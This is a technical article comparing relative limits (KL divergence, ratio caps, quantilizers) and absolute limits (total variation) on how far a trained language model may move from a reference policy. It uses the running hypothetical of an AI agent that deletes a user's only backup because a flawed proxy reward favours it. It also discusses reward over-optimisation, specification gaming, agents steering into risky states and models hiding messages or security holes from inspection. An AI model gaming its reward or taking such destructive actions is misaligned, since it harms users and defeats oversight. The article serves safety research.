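# Relative and absolute limits on how far an AI may deviate from a reference policy

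## What it means to limit deviation from a reference

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, or state. A large language model is a policy in this sense. Its action is usually the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and its state is the prompt plus every token written so far. The model draws one token from its probabilities, appends it and repeats, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For an AI agent that uses software tools, an action may also be a larger unit, such as a command.

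Developers first train a model to imitate text and then train it further with rewards, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The score may come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks answers to mathematical problems. Both are proxy rewards, which only approximate what the designers want, and a model trained hard enough to maximise one drifts into odd behaviour. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions repeated text, switches of language and readable reasoning with badly wrong answers. A better reward would not fully solve this. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring text, so the model would lose its variety even if the reward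 were flawless.

The common remedy is to limit how far the trained policy may move from a reference policy. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The limit can be relative or absolute.

Suppose an AI agent is tidying a user's files and could delete the only backup. The reference gives this harmful action a probability of 0.000001 and an ordinary action, such as asking the user first, a probability of 0.99. Other actions share the remaining 0.009999.

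A relative limit makes the permitted change in an action's probability depend on its probability under the reference. If no probability may rise or fall by more than a fifth of its reference value, the harmful action can rise from 0.000001 to at most 0.0000012. The same rule would let the ordinary action fall from 0.99 to 0.792, but probabilities must sum to 1 and all the other actions together can gain only 0.002, so the ordinary action cannot fall below 0.988.

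An absolute limit allows every probability to change by the same amount. If that amount is 0.01, the probability of the ordinary action can fall to 0.98, much as before. The probability of the harmful action can rise to 0.010001, about ten thousand times its old value. An agent that faces this choice every day would then delete a backup every few months instead of once in about 2,700 years.

### The measure and the allowance

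A relative limit measures deviation by ratios of probabilities, while an absolute limit measures it by differences between them. How much deviation to allow, and whether to fix that amount or vary it from case to case, are separate choices. A fixed amount is easy to confuse with an absolute limit because people also call fixed numbers "absolute".

The most widely used measure, KL divergence, shows why the distinction matters. An action's probability ratio is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the actions the new policy takes, measured in nats. A limit of 10 nats is the same number for every prompt, but it is still a relative limit because the measure is built from ratios. For example, a policy that always deletes the backup is 13.8 nats from the reference, which exceeds the limit, while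 a policy that always asks first is only 0.01 nats away. Both policies always take a single action, but the first has more than a thousand times the divergence of the second.

Conversely, a limit can be absolute within each state but vary from state to state. For example, a developer could allow every probability to move by up to 0.01 in casual conversation but by only 0.0001 when the agent has administrator rights.

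Failing to state whether a limit applies to the whole response, the average per token, or each token separately does the most harm when responses vary in length. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens. A total of 10 nats therefore averages 0.1 nats per token over 100 tokens, but only 0.001 over 10,000. If the limit instead fixes the average per token, the total allowed grows with the length of the response. At 0.01 nats per token, a 10,000-token response may use 100 nats, enough to make seven one-in-a-million choices certain while every other token keeps its old probabilities. Bounding each token separately prevents the divergence from being concentrated this way, and *TROLL* (2025) describes a training method of this kind.

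KL divergence also depends on which policy's actions it is averaged over. If the new policy stops using a harmless action to which the reference gave probability 0.009, KL divergence as defined above, which averages over the new policy's actions, rises by only about 0.009 nats. It would be infinite if averaged over the reference's actions. *ARMOR* (2026) cites this asymmetry as the reason the penalty did not stop the policy from discarding valid lines of reasoning in training on reasoning tasks. Most authors call the average under the new policy "reverse" KL, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls the same formula "forward", so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name.

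### Two purposes of a reference

In each round of reinforcement learning, the current language model writes a batch of responses, a reward function scores them, and the developers' software updates the model, often several times from the same batch. The version that wrote the batch, called the rollout policy, is also a reference, but Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) state in *OR Else* that it and the frozen reference "serve different purposes". Staying close to the frozen reference keeps the model's behaviour near what the developers already accept, while staying close to the rollout policy keeps each update reliable.

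Reliability is an issue because the scores describe texts that the rollout policy wrote. They are a good guide to nearby policies and a poor one to distant policies. The set of policies close enough for the update to be trusted is the trust region. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on this. Let responses have at most T tokens and rewards lie between −ξ and ξ. Let D be the total variation distance between the two policies (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event) in the state where it is greatest. Then the true gain from an update falls short of the estimated gain by at most

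2ξ · T(T − 1) · D²

With 1,000 tokens, ξ = 1 and D = 0.001, the shortfall can reach almost 2, which is the whole range of the reward, so the guarantee is worthless. With D = 0.0001, the shortfall is at most 0.02. The formula does not depend on whether the rollout policy behaves well, so a trust region could be centred on a policy that deletes backups.

An experiment by the same group shows how specific this purpose is. They trained a small reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach perfect accuracy. Accuracy did approach that level when the reference was the probabilities with which the model had actually generated its samples. Training collapsed when they instead used probabilities recomputed by the training software from identical parameters. The two references differ only because of numerical discrepancies between the software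 that generates samples and the software that trains the model. The result is strong evidence about updates, but the discrepancy would hardly matter to a developer deciding which model to trust as a standard of conduct.

Limiting each update also doesn't limit the total deviation from the original reference, because the rollout policy changes during training. If each update can multiply a probability by up to 1.2, fifty updates can multiply it by about 9,100, raising the probability of the deletion from one in a million to about 0.009 without breaking the limit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a Chinese reasoning model, notes that the policy can end up far from its initial reference over thousands of training steps. Ratio clipping, the usual way to keep updates small, is an even looser limit because it removes an incentive to move further but sets no hard bound.

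Many training objectives limit deviation from both the rollout policy and a frozen reference. The objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compares each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the rollout policy, and adds a separate KL penalty towards the frozen reference. It also discards low-scoring responses on which the current policy has moved too far from the rollout policy, measured by the average log ratio of the two policies' token probabilities.

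The formula alone does not show what a limit is for. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses the standard KL penalty with the rollout policy as the reference and no frozen model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) does the same in experiments that start from scratch, where no trusted model exists. Without the penalty, the error grew over training when rewards were sparse.

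Resetting the reference is a middle case. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) proves that a basic reinforcement learning algorithm can need exponentially many steps when its KL penalty is measured from the original model. The probability of the best response can collapse on the way, even while the average reward rises. Regularly moving the reference to the latest policy avoids this problem, because each stretch of training can stay close to its reference while the whole run moves far from the original model. This is a good reason to reset when the goal is fast learning. But if the reference is there to keep the probability of the deletion at one in a million, resetting it allows the large cumulative change it was supposed to prevent.

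### The KL-penalised objective and its solution

Write q(a) for the reference's probability of an action, p(a) for the new policy's and r(a) for the reward. In a given situation, the standard objective is to choose p so as to maximise

average reward under p − β · KL(p, q)

The coefficient β is a price: the amount of reward that one more nat of deviation has to earn. The best policy has a closed form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. The probabilities must sum to one, so add a multiplier λ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

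r(a) − β · (log(p(a)/q(a)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranged, log p(a) equals log q(a) plus r(a)/β plus a constant that is the same for every action. Taking exponentials gives

p(a) = q(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Each action keeps its probability under the reference, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

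In a version of the example with only two actions, the reference gives deletion a probability of 0.000001 and asking first a probability of 0.999999. An error in the proxy gives deletion a reward of 10 and asking a reward of 0. With β = 1, deletion's reference probability is multiplied by exp(10), about 22,000, and becomes 0.0216 after renormalising. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 485 million and the probability becomes 0.998. If the reference had given deletion a probability of exactly zero, it would stay at zero for any finite reward and any positive β, whereas an absolute limit of 0.01 would let it rise to 0.01.

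*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty stops the model from giving any probability to something the reference gives zero, because the divergence would be infinite. It adds that language models seldom give a token exactly zero, though whole responses can have astronomically small probabilities. A reference probability of zero therefore protects much more strongly than a very small one. The penalty for making an action certain grows only with the logarithm of its rarity under the reference, so it is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million action and 27.6 for a one-in-a-trillion action. *CARE-RFT* (2026) argues that even this is too restrictive, because the penalty has no upper bound as the reference's probability approaches zero, and so keeps the model away from unlikely tokens that might lead to new ways of reasoning.

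The closed form also shows the effect of resetting the reference. If each round uses the previous round's solution as its reference, the exponential factors multiply, and the result after m rounds is q(a) · exp(m · r(a)/β), renormalised. After two rounds at β = 1, the probability of the deletion is 0.998, the same as after one round at β = 0.5. Ten rounds give the same result as one round with β a tenth as large.

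### Penalties and budgets

A penalty lowers the policy's score as it deviates further from the reference, while a budget forbids deviation beyond a set amount. With a KL budget and a known reward, the best policy has the same form as before, but the developer no longer chooses β, which takes the value that makes the policy just fit the budget. The penalty and the budget are therefore interchangeable for one known reward.

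A penalty and a budget have different effects when the reward is wrong by an unknown amount. In the two-action example with β = 1, the mistaken reward of 10 moves the policy 0.19 nats from the reference. If the mistake is 20 instead, the same penalty lets the policy move 13.8 nats and delete the backup almost every time. A budget of 0.19 nats would keep the probability of deletion at 0.0216 in both cases, and for any larger error. A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, unless the reference gives the action zero probability.

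Budgets are harder to enforce. A language model uses the same parameters to compute its probabilities in every state, so an update meant for one state also changes the probabilities in others that nobody checks. The method in *TROLL* replaces the model's output at each token with the closest distribution inside the budget, and trains on that distribution. According to the paper, the model's output before this correction may still stray arbitrarily far.

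Lambert writes that most training from human feedback, as of 2026, uses a KL penalty towards a reference model, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls such terms ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models. The penalty has become less automatic with training on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a second stage of training in which a coefficient of 0.001 pulled the model back almost to its reference; the developers set β to zero for every model they released. The team behind Olmo 3, an open model, also dropped the term, calling this "a common practice" (quoted in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*), and reported neither over-optimisation nor instability as a result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the term but varies its strength by subject, and reports that for mathematics a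 weak penalty or none can work better.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training without the KL term raises the risk that a model loses existing abilities. In the case of the deleted backup, setting β = 0 removes the frozen reference from the objective, so the only remaining limit is on deviation from the rollout policy, which changes every round.

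## How far each limit lets a rare action rise

How much a limit restricts a rare action depends on the measure as well as the number. With a limit of 0.1, the probability of deleting the backup can be at most about three in ten thousand under chi-squared divergence, but it can reach one in 84 under KL divergence. A short calculation gives the highest probability any action can reach under these two measures, and also under total variation distance and the probability ratio.

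### Four measures of deviation

As before, q(a) is the probability of action a under the reference policy, and p(a) is its probability under the new policy in the same situation. An event is any set of actions, such as all the commands that would delete the backup.

For total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any one event, Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives the formula

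TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

where the sum runs over all actions. The half is there because whatever some actions gain, others lose. Some authors leave it out, including van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, so a limit of 0.02 in their convention is a limit of 0.01 here. Limiting total variation distance is stricter than giving each action its own allowance. If the reference spreads its probability evenly over a hundred ordinary actions, an allowance of 0.01 per action would let all of that probability move to a hundred harmful ones. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets only 0.01 move in total.

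A ratio cap requires p(a)/q(a) ≤ c for every action, so it restricts only increases in probability. The same cap also holds for every event, because an event's probability under each policy is the sum of the probabilities of its actions. Quantilizers, which sample from the best-scoring share of the reference's actions, satisfy such a cap.

The formula for KL divergence, in its usual direction, is

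KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a))

Chi-squared divergence averages, over the reference's actions, the squared difference between the ratio and one:

χ²(p, q) = Σ q(a) · (p(a)/q(a) − 1)² = Σ (p(a) − q(a))² / q(a)

Because of the division by q(a), changing a rare action's probability adds more to the sum than changing a common action's probability by the same amount. A shift of 0.001 adds 0.000002 if the action's reference probability is 0.5, and 1 if it is 0.000001. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, warn that rare tokens can dominate a penalty of this type, since a language model's vocabulary is large and most of its tokens are improbable at any given point.

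### Reducing the problem to two outcomes

A language model may choose among 100,000 tokens, but finding the ceiling for one action requires considering only two outcomes: the model takes the action or it does not. Let q be the action's probability under the reference policy and p its probability under the new one. The new policy must spread the remaining 1 − p over the other actions. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a given p, the new policy deviates least from the reference when it multiplies the other actions' reference probabilities by the same factor, (1 − p)/(1 − q). Scaling them unevenly would use up some of the allowed deviation without raising p.

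The same reduction works for an event made of several actions. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, start from the data-processing inequality, by which merging actions into groups never increases a divergence. The two-outcome divergence is therefore never larger than the full one. The two are equal when the policy multiplies all the reference probabilities within each group by the same factor, so the resulting ceilings are exact.

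With two outcomes, a total variation limit of d becomes p − q ≤ d, so

p ≤ q + d

A ratio cap of c gives

p ≤ c · q

For chi-squared divergence, the two terms (p − q)²/q and (p − q)²/(1 − q) add up to (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). A limit of x therefore gives

p ≤ q + √(x · q(1 − q))

A KL limit of k becomes

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ k

which has no solution in elementary functions. The left side grows steadily as p rises from q, though, so a computer can find the ceiling by repeatedly halving an interval. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that this numerical answer is tighter than the usual approximations.

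The table shows the highest probability that each limit permits. No ceiling can exceed 1.

| Reference probability | Total variation ≤ 0.01 | Ratio ≤ 2 | KL ≤ 0.1 nats | Chi-squared ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.010001 | 0.000002 | 0.0119 | 0.000317 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0805 | 0.0415 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.720 | 0.658 |

At the probabilities in the second row, an agent that faces the choice once a day would delete a backup about every 100 days under the total variation limit, every 84 days under the KL limit, every nine years under the chi-squared limit, and every 1,400 years under the ratio cap. The ranking is different for an action with a reference probability of 0.5. The ratio cap then permits any increase, and the total variation limit is the strictest of the four.

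Yao and colleagues rewrite an absolute limit as a limit on the ratio, which explains the reversal. If an action has probability q under the reference policy, letting its probability move by d is the same as letting the ratio of its new probability to q move by d/q. An allowance of 0.01 therefore lets the ratio reach about 10,000 for a one-in-a-million action, but only 1.02 for an action that the reference policy takes half the time.

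The four budgets in the table are not of comparable size, so they don't show that KL is generally looser than an absolute limit. A fairer comparison sets each budget so that an action with probability 0.5 can rise to at most 0.6. This requires a total variation limit of 0.1, a ratio cap of 1.2, a KL limit of 0.0201 nats or a chi-squared limit of 0.04. The deletion's probability can then rise to 0.1 under total variation, 0.0029 under KL, 0.0002 under chi-squared and 0.0000012 under the ratio cap. KL is stricter here than the absolute limit and looser than the ratio cap, but it still lets the deletion become 2,900 times more likely.

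### Why KL protects rare actions so weakly

KL weights the logarithm of each ratio by how often the new policy takes the action. Even an enormous ratio therefore costs little if the policy takes the action one time in a hundred. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an approximation for raising an outcome from a tiny probability q to a small but much larger p while leaving everything else in proportion:

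cost ≈ p · log(p/q)

They apply it to a text that a search algorithm found, to which the language model Llama 2-chat gave a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². A policy that produced this text 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like the original model, would be only 13.35 nats from that model. That is slightly less than the 13.8 nats needed to make a one-in-a-million action certain. Their paper is about rewards with extreme errors, where it matters a great deal that a small divergence allows such large increases in probability.

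A bound that Gerchinovitz and colleagues use shows the same dependence without approximation. The two-outcome KL is at least p · log(1/q) − log 2, because the terms that do not involve q can lower it by at most log 2. Hence

p ≤ (k + log 2) / log(1/q)

Under a KL limit, the ceiling depends on the reference probability only through its logarithm. If the deletion's reference probability falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the ceiling under a limit of 0.1 nats falls only from 0.0119 to 0.0047. The same drop lowers the ceiling by a factor of a thousand under a chi-squared limit and a million under a ratio cap, and hardly changes it under a total variation limit.

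A strict enough KL budget can keep the deletion rare, but it would also restrict everything else. To keep the probability at or below 0.000002, the budget would have to be about 0.0000004 nats. An action with a reference probability of 0.5 could then rise only to about 0.5004, so the policy could hardly learn anything in that situation.

A ratio cap does imply a KL limit. Van Erven and Harremoës show that

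KL(p, q) ≤ log(1 + χ²(p, q)) ≤ log(largest ratio)

so a cap of 2 guarantees a KL divergence of at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, and a chi-squared divergence of at most 1. The implication does not run the other way. A KL budget of 0.693 nats lets the deletion reach 0.068, which is 34,000 times what the cap allows.

A limit on KL divergence rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference policy, but it restricts rare actions much less than the word "relative" suggests. A developer who needs a one-in-a-million action to stay about that rare should cap the ratio of the action's probability under the AI's policy to its probability under the reference.

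### The direction of KL

The reversed divergence averages over the reference's actions instead:

KL(q, p) = Σ q(a) · log(q(a)/p(a))

With this direction, a limit of 0.1 nats lets the deletion rise to 0.095, eight times the ceiling under the usual direction. It lets an action with a reference probability of exactly zero rise just as far. Such an action has no weight in the average, so the only cost comes from the other actions, which all lose a little probability to make room for it. If they each shrink by the factor 1 − p, the divergence is −log(1 − p), and a limit of k gives

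p ≤ 1 − e⁻ᵏ

For rare actions, the reversed divergence therefore works almost like an absolute limit. It stops the policy from dropping the reference's actions altogether, but doesn't prevent new behaviour. The direction of the divergence matters much less for common actions. An action with probability 0.5 under the reference policy can rise to at most 0.713 with the reversed divergence and 0.720 with the usual one.

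Both directions of the KL divergence are in use. The penalty that Kwa and colleagues study, which is standard in training from human feedback, averages over the new policy's actions. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) limits each update with an average over the old policy's actions, which suits an algorithm that samples from the old policy. A training run that uses both this kind of limit and the standard penalty has two KL terms with opposite effects on actions that the reference never takes.

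### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL limit into a limit on total variation distance:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p, q)/2)

Because total variation distance is the same in both directions, the inequality holds for either direction of KL. Canonne proves it through two outcomes. For p above q, the two-outcome KL equals the integral, from q to p, of

(p − x) / (x(1 − x))

Since x(1 − x) is at most ¼, the integral is at least 4 times the integral of (p − x), which is 2(p − q)². The same argument covers a decrease. Applying this bound to the event whose probability changes most gives the inequality.

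When x is near one half, x(1 − x) is close to ¼ and the inequality is nearly exact. A KL limit of 0.1 nats implies a total variation distance of at most 0.224, and an action with a reference probability of 0.5 can gain 0.220. Under the same limit, the deletion can gain only 0.0119, so the inequality overstates its possible change by a factor of 19. This happens because the proof replaces 1/(x(1 − x)) with 4, but the true value is about a million when x is one in a million.

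Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a refined version that takes the reference probability into account:

p ≤ q + √(k / max(log(1/q), 2))

This lowers the bound for the deletion to 0.085, still seven times too high. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* (2012) derives a correction for the reference as a whole, which depends on how close any event's probability comes to one half. In the original example, asking first has a probability of 0.99, so no event comes close. For small deviations, the largest total variation distance that a KL limit permits is therefore only about a fifth of Pinsker's figure. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on delayed feedback in training, reports simulations on a benchmark decision problem in which a bound based partly on Pinsker's inequality was also too high, by a factor of about ten at small KL. No run exceeded the bound.

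A bound that is too high is still valid, but it is a poor guide to choosing a budget. A developer who wants to keep total variation distance below 0.01 would get a KL limit of 0.0002 nats from Pinsker's inequality. That limit keeps the probability of the deletion to about 0.00006, far below the 0.01 the developer would accept.

Above 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality only says that total variation distance is below some number greater than 1, which is always true. Canonne recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound for this range:

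TV(p, q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(p, q)))

At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the upper bound on total variation distance is 0.99998. The policies must therefore overlap slightly, but a developer can conclude little else about their behaviour from the KL divergence alone.

### Actions that take several tokens

The table assumes that the limit applies to the whole action. If it applies to each token separately, the ranking can turn upside down.

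Suppose the command that deletes the backup is twenty tokens long, and the reference policy assigns each token a probability of 0.501 given the earlier ones. The whole command again has a probability of about one in a million. A ratio cap of 2 on each token allows every token, and therefore the whole command, to become certain. Under the other per-token limits from the table, the command's probability can rise to 0.0014 with KL, 0.00024 with chi-squared, and 0.0000015 with total variation, which allows each token to rise only to 0.511.

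The absolute limit now gives the best protection because every token in the rare command is common. If instead one token had a probability of 0.000001 and the other nineteen were nearly certain, the figures in the table would hold. A ratio cap reliably protects against rare actions only when it applies to the whole action.

### Average and worst-case limits

A policy acts in many situations, so a developer must also decide how to combine the divergences across them. An average limit bounds the mean divergence, weighted by how often each situation occurs. A worst-case limit bounds the divergence in every situation.

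Suppose one request in a thousand is to free space on a disk that holds the only backup, and the reference policy deletes the backup with probability 0.000001 on those requests. A new policy always deletes it on those requests and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference. Its divergence from the reference is 13.8 nats on those requests and zero on all others, so the average is 0.0138 nats, about a seventh of an average limit of 0.1 nats. A worst-case limit of 0.1 nats would cap the probability of deletion at 0.0119 on those requests, however rare they were. The average limit would let the policy make deletion certain if such requests made up less than about one in 138.

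An average total variation limit of 0.01 has the same weakness, since the new policy's average distance is only 0.001. Making the deletion certain gives a chi-squared divergence of 999,999 in the rare situation, or about 1,000 on average, so an average chi-squared limit of 0.1 rules it out. That limit still lets the probability of deletion in the rare situation reach 0.01, compared with 0.000317 under a worst-case limit of 0.1.

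An average limit does control how often an action happens overall. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the two-outcome calculation also works for averages. If the reference deletes the backup in one case in a million overall, an average KL limit of 0.1 nats keeps the new overall rate at or below 0.0119. This is enough if every deletion does the same harm and the mix of requests stays the same, but not if the harm is greatest in the rare situation or if someone can bring that situation about on purpose, such as a user who discovers which request triggers the deletion and sends it every time.

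Schulman and colleagues prove that a trust-region update will not make the policy worse, but the guarantee depends on the largest KL divergence in any state. They considered a separate constraint for every state impractical, so they limited the average divergence instead and reported similar performance in their experiments. This is good evidence for using the average to raise the total reward of simulated robots and game-playing agents, which was their purpose. But a change in one state in a thousand would barely affect that total, so the result is weak support for relying on averages where a single rare action could do serious harm.

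An average limit also depends on which policy's states are averaged. Schulman and colleagues average over the states that the old policy visits, and Kwa and colleagues over those that the new policy visits. The difference matters when an agent can steer itself into the dangerous situation, for example by choosing to clean up disks that nobody asked it to touch. If the new policy is in that situation for half of its decisions and the old policy for one in a thousand, the deletions add 6.9 nats to an average over the new policy's states but only 0.0138 nats to an average over the old policy's.

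## The argument that limits should scale with the reference

Developers who could list every disastrous action could forbid those actions and let the policy move freely everywhere else. The case for relative limits is for developers who cannot write such a list. It runs as follows:

1. The reference policy rarely or never causes a disaster.
2. The developers cannot list the possible disasters in advance.
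3. A ratio cap of c lets no event become more than c times as likely as it is under the reference.
4. The new policy's expected harm is therefore at most c times the reference's.

The third premise covers every event at once, including the deletion of the backup, even if nobody thought of it.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a strong reason to accept the second premise. A model can hide a secret message in an image, or a security hole in a long program, in ways that provably no inspection of the output can detect. The paper therefore proves its guarantee for every possible set of unsafe outputs. It also argues that multiplying the risk is tolerable for deliberate sabotage, because a safe model should be extremely unlikely to attempt it. If that risk is one in a million, multiplying it by ten still gives only one in 100,000. This argument does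 not extend to a mistake that the reference makes in one case out of five.

Copyright law supplied an early use of this reasoning. The comparison there is with a "safe" model that never saw the protected work and so would hardly ever reproduce it by chance. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) also works out what happens when the limit is a KL divergence of k bits instead of a ratio cap. For any event E,

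p(E) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) · safe(E) + δ

where δ is the probability that the logarithm of the ratio strays from its average by more than a share ε. The added δ matters a great deal for rare disasters. Take a policy that deletes the backup 1% of the time, when the reference does so once in a million, and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its divergence is only about 0.12 bits, but the inequality can hold only if the factor is close to 10,000 or δ is close to 0.01. Premise 3 therefore fails for KL unless the ratio is nearly the same across almost everything the policy does.

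*Anchored Decoding* (2026) nevertheless uses KL as its main measure, with a budget for the whole response that keeps a stronger model near one trained only on permissively licensed text. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy even the stricter ratio version and still enable verbatim copying. The guarantee compares the model's answer to a prompt with a safe model's answer to the same prompt, which does not ensure that no user will end up with a copy.

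### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent that obeys a ratio cap and named it a quantilizer. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, says that if the reference is a distribution of human actions, the agent behaves like a compromise between a person and a maximiser.

A quantilizer has one setting, a fraction f. (The literature usually calls it q, but q already stands for the reference's probabilities here.) The agent ranks the reference's actions by proxy reward and works down from the top, adding up their reference probabilities until the total reaches f. If an action would take the total past f, the agent keeps only the part of its probability needed to reach f. It discards the rest, divides the remaining probabilities by f so that they sum to one, and draws an action from the resulting distribution.

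Suppose the proxy reward for tidying files is the disk space freed, and the reference chooses among four actions. With f = 0.1, the first two actions make up exactly the top tenth.

| Action | Space freed | Reference probability | Quantilizer, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only backup | 500 GB | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Remove duplicate files | 80 GB | 0.099999 | 0.99999 |
| Clear the cache | 20 GB | 0.3 | 0 |
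| Ask the user first | 0 GB | 0.6 | 0 |

The reference frees 14 GB on average and the quantilizer frees 80 GB. If losing the backup costs the user $50,000 and the other actions cost nothing, the quantilizer raises the expected loss from 5 cents per task to 50 cents. A maximiser would delete the backup every time, freeing 500 GB and costing the user $50,000.

The bound behind these figures takes one line to prove. Let C(a) be the cost of action a, which the proxy leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Dividing by f is the only way a probability can rise, so p(a) ≤ q(a)/f for every action, and

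expected cost = Σ p(a) · C(a) ≤ (1/f) · Σ q(a) · C(a)

The sum on the right is the reference's expected cost. Therefore, even if C is unknown, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the reference's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times the reference's.

In the example, reducing f to 0.01 would free only another 0.04 GB per task and raise the expected loss to $5. Most of the benefit comes from an ordinary action that the reference already takes a tenth of the time, and a quantilizer works best in such cases.

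A quantilizer also gets the most proxy reward that a ratio cap allows. If no probability may exceed 1/f times its reference value, the best policy raises the top-scoring action's probability to its cap, then the next one's, and continues until the probabilities sum to 1.

### Why the ratio is the right quantity

The bound shows that a ratio cap is enough to control unknown costs. A second theorem of Taylor's, restated in Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), shows that no weaker limit is enough. Suppose the developers know only that the reference's expected cost is at most k. In the worst case, all of the cost falls on the action whose ratio rose most. If that action costs k/q(a) and every other action costs nothing, the reference's expected cost is k and the new policy's is k · p(a)/q(a). The largest ratio is therefore the maximum factor by which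 expected cost can grow.

For an action the reference takes one time in a million, the total variation and KL limits compared earlier both allow this factor to exceed 10,000. If the reference never takes the action, a total variation limit does not bound the factor.

Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* argues that worst-case errors matter even if the world isn't adversarial, because the optimiser selects for them. A proxy that overrates the reference's actions by at most one point on average can still overrate an action the reference takes one time in a million by a million points. An agent that searches for the highest score is likely to find such an action if one exists. Assuming the worst error everywhere is therefore not arbitrary when the agent is good at searching, though it is still pessimistic, and a developer who knew more about the errors could safely permit more deviation.

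The condition that costs are never negative is easier to overlook. Suppose the reference tests the backup in 10% of tasks, which scores nothing on the proxy but saves the user $100 on average. In another 10% it removes old folders, which frees a lot of space but costs the user $100.50. The two effects nearly cancel, so the reference's hidden cost averages 5 cents per task. If removing old folders ranks highest on the proxy, a 0.1-quantilizer does it every time and never tests the backup, so its hidden cost is $100.50 per task, about 2,000 times the reference's.

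Carey uses this condition to identify where quantilizers make sense. Where hidden losses can be unlimited but hidden benefits cannot, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to b, the guarantee worsens by b(1 − f)/f, or 9b when f = 0.1. If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee. Carey suggests in *When to use quantilization* that a fully general, autonomous task belongs to this last case, because the demonstrated actions may have far-reaching effects that nobody tracked.

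Carey's experiments give modest support for quantilizers in practice. In three simulated games (a car on a hill, a hopping robot and video pinball), the proxy reward differed from the true score. Maximisers exploited the proxy in all three and did worse than the quantilizers on the true score. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and at pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. However, the quantilizers had to learn from recorded games, and the top 1% of 380 pinball recordings is about four games, so this is a poor test of the theory.

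### What a total variation budget rewards

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem that supports the case against absolute limits. The theorem concerns the policy with the highest expected proxy reward among all those within a fixed total variation distance of the reference. If this policy gives any action a higher probability than the reference does, that action is optimal for the proxy. This holds even if the reference is a perfectly trustworthy policy rather than an imitation of one.

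Suppose an agent has three options. Deleting the backup has a proxy score of 10 and a reference probability of 0.000001. Removing duplicates scores 6 and has a probability of 0.3. Asking first scores 1 and has a probability of 0.699999. A total variation budget of 0.01 lets the policy shift 0.01 of probability from asking to another action. Shifting it to duplicate removal raises the expected score by 0.05, and shifting it to deletion raises the expected score by 0.09. The policy with the highest expected score therefore shifts the whole 0.01 to deletion, and would do so even if removing duplicates scored 9.99.

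The general proof uses the same exchange. Suppose the best policy within the limit gave a suboptimal action more probability than the reference does. Moving a small part of that increase to an optimal action, and behaving optimally afterwards, would raise the expected reward. Removing the probability brings the policy closer to the reference, and adding it elsewhere moves the policy away by no more than the same amount, so the new policy is still within the limit. This contradicts the assumption that the original policy was the best. The argument works because an absolute limit counts a given increase in probability the same for every action.

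With a ratio cap of 2, deletion in the example instead rises to 0.000002, removing duplicates rises to 0.6, and asking falls to just under 0.4. Deletion still gains probability first, but it soon reaches its cap. With a KL penalty and β = 5, deletion rises to 0.000004 and removing duplicates to 0.54. These figures are much safer than you would expect from the KL ceilings because deletion's proxy score is only moderately too high.

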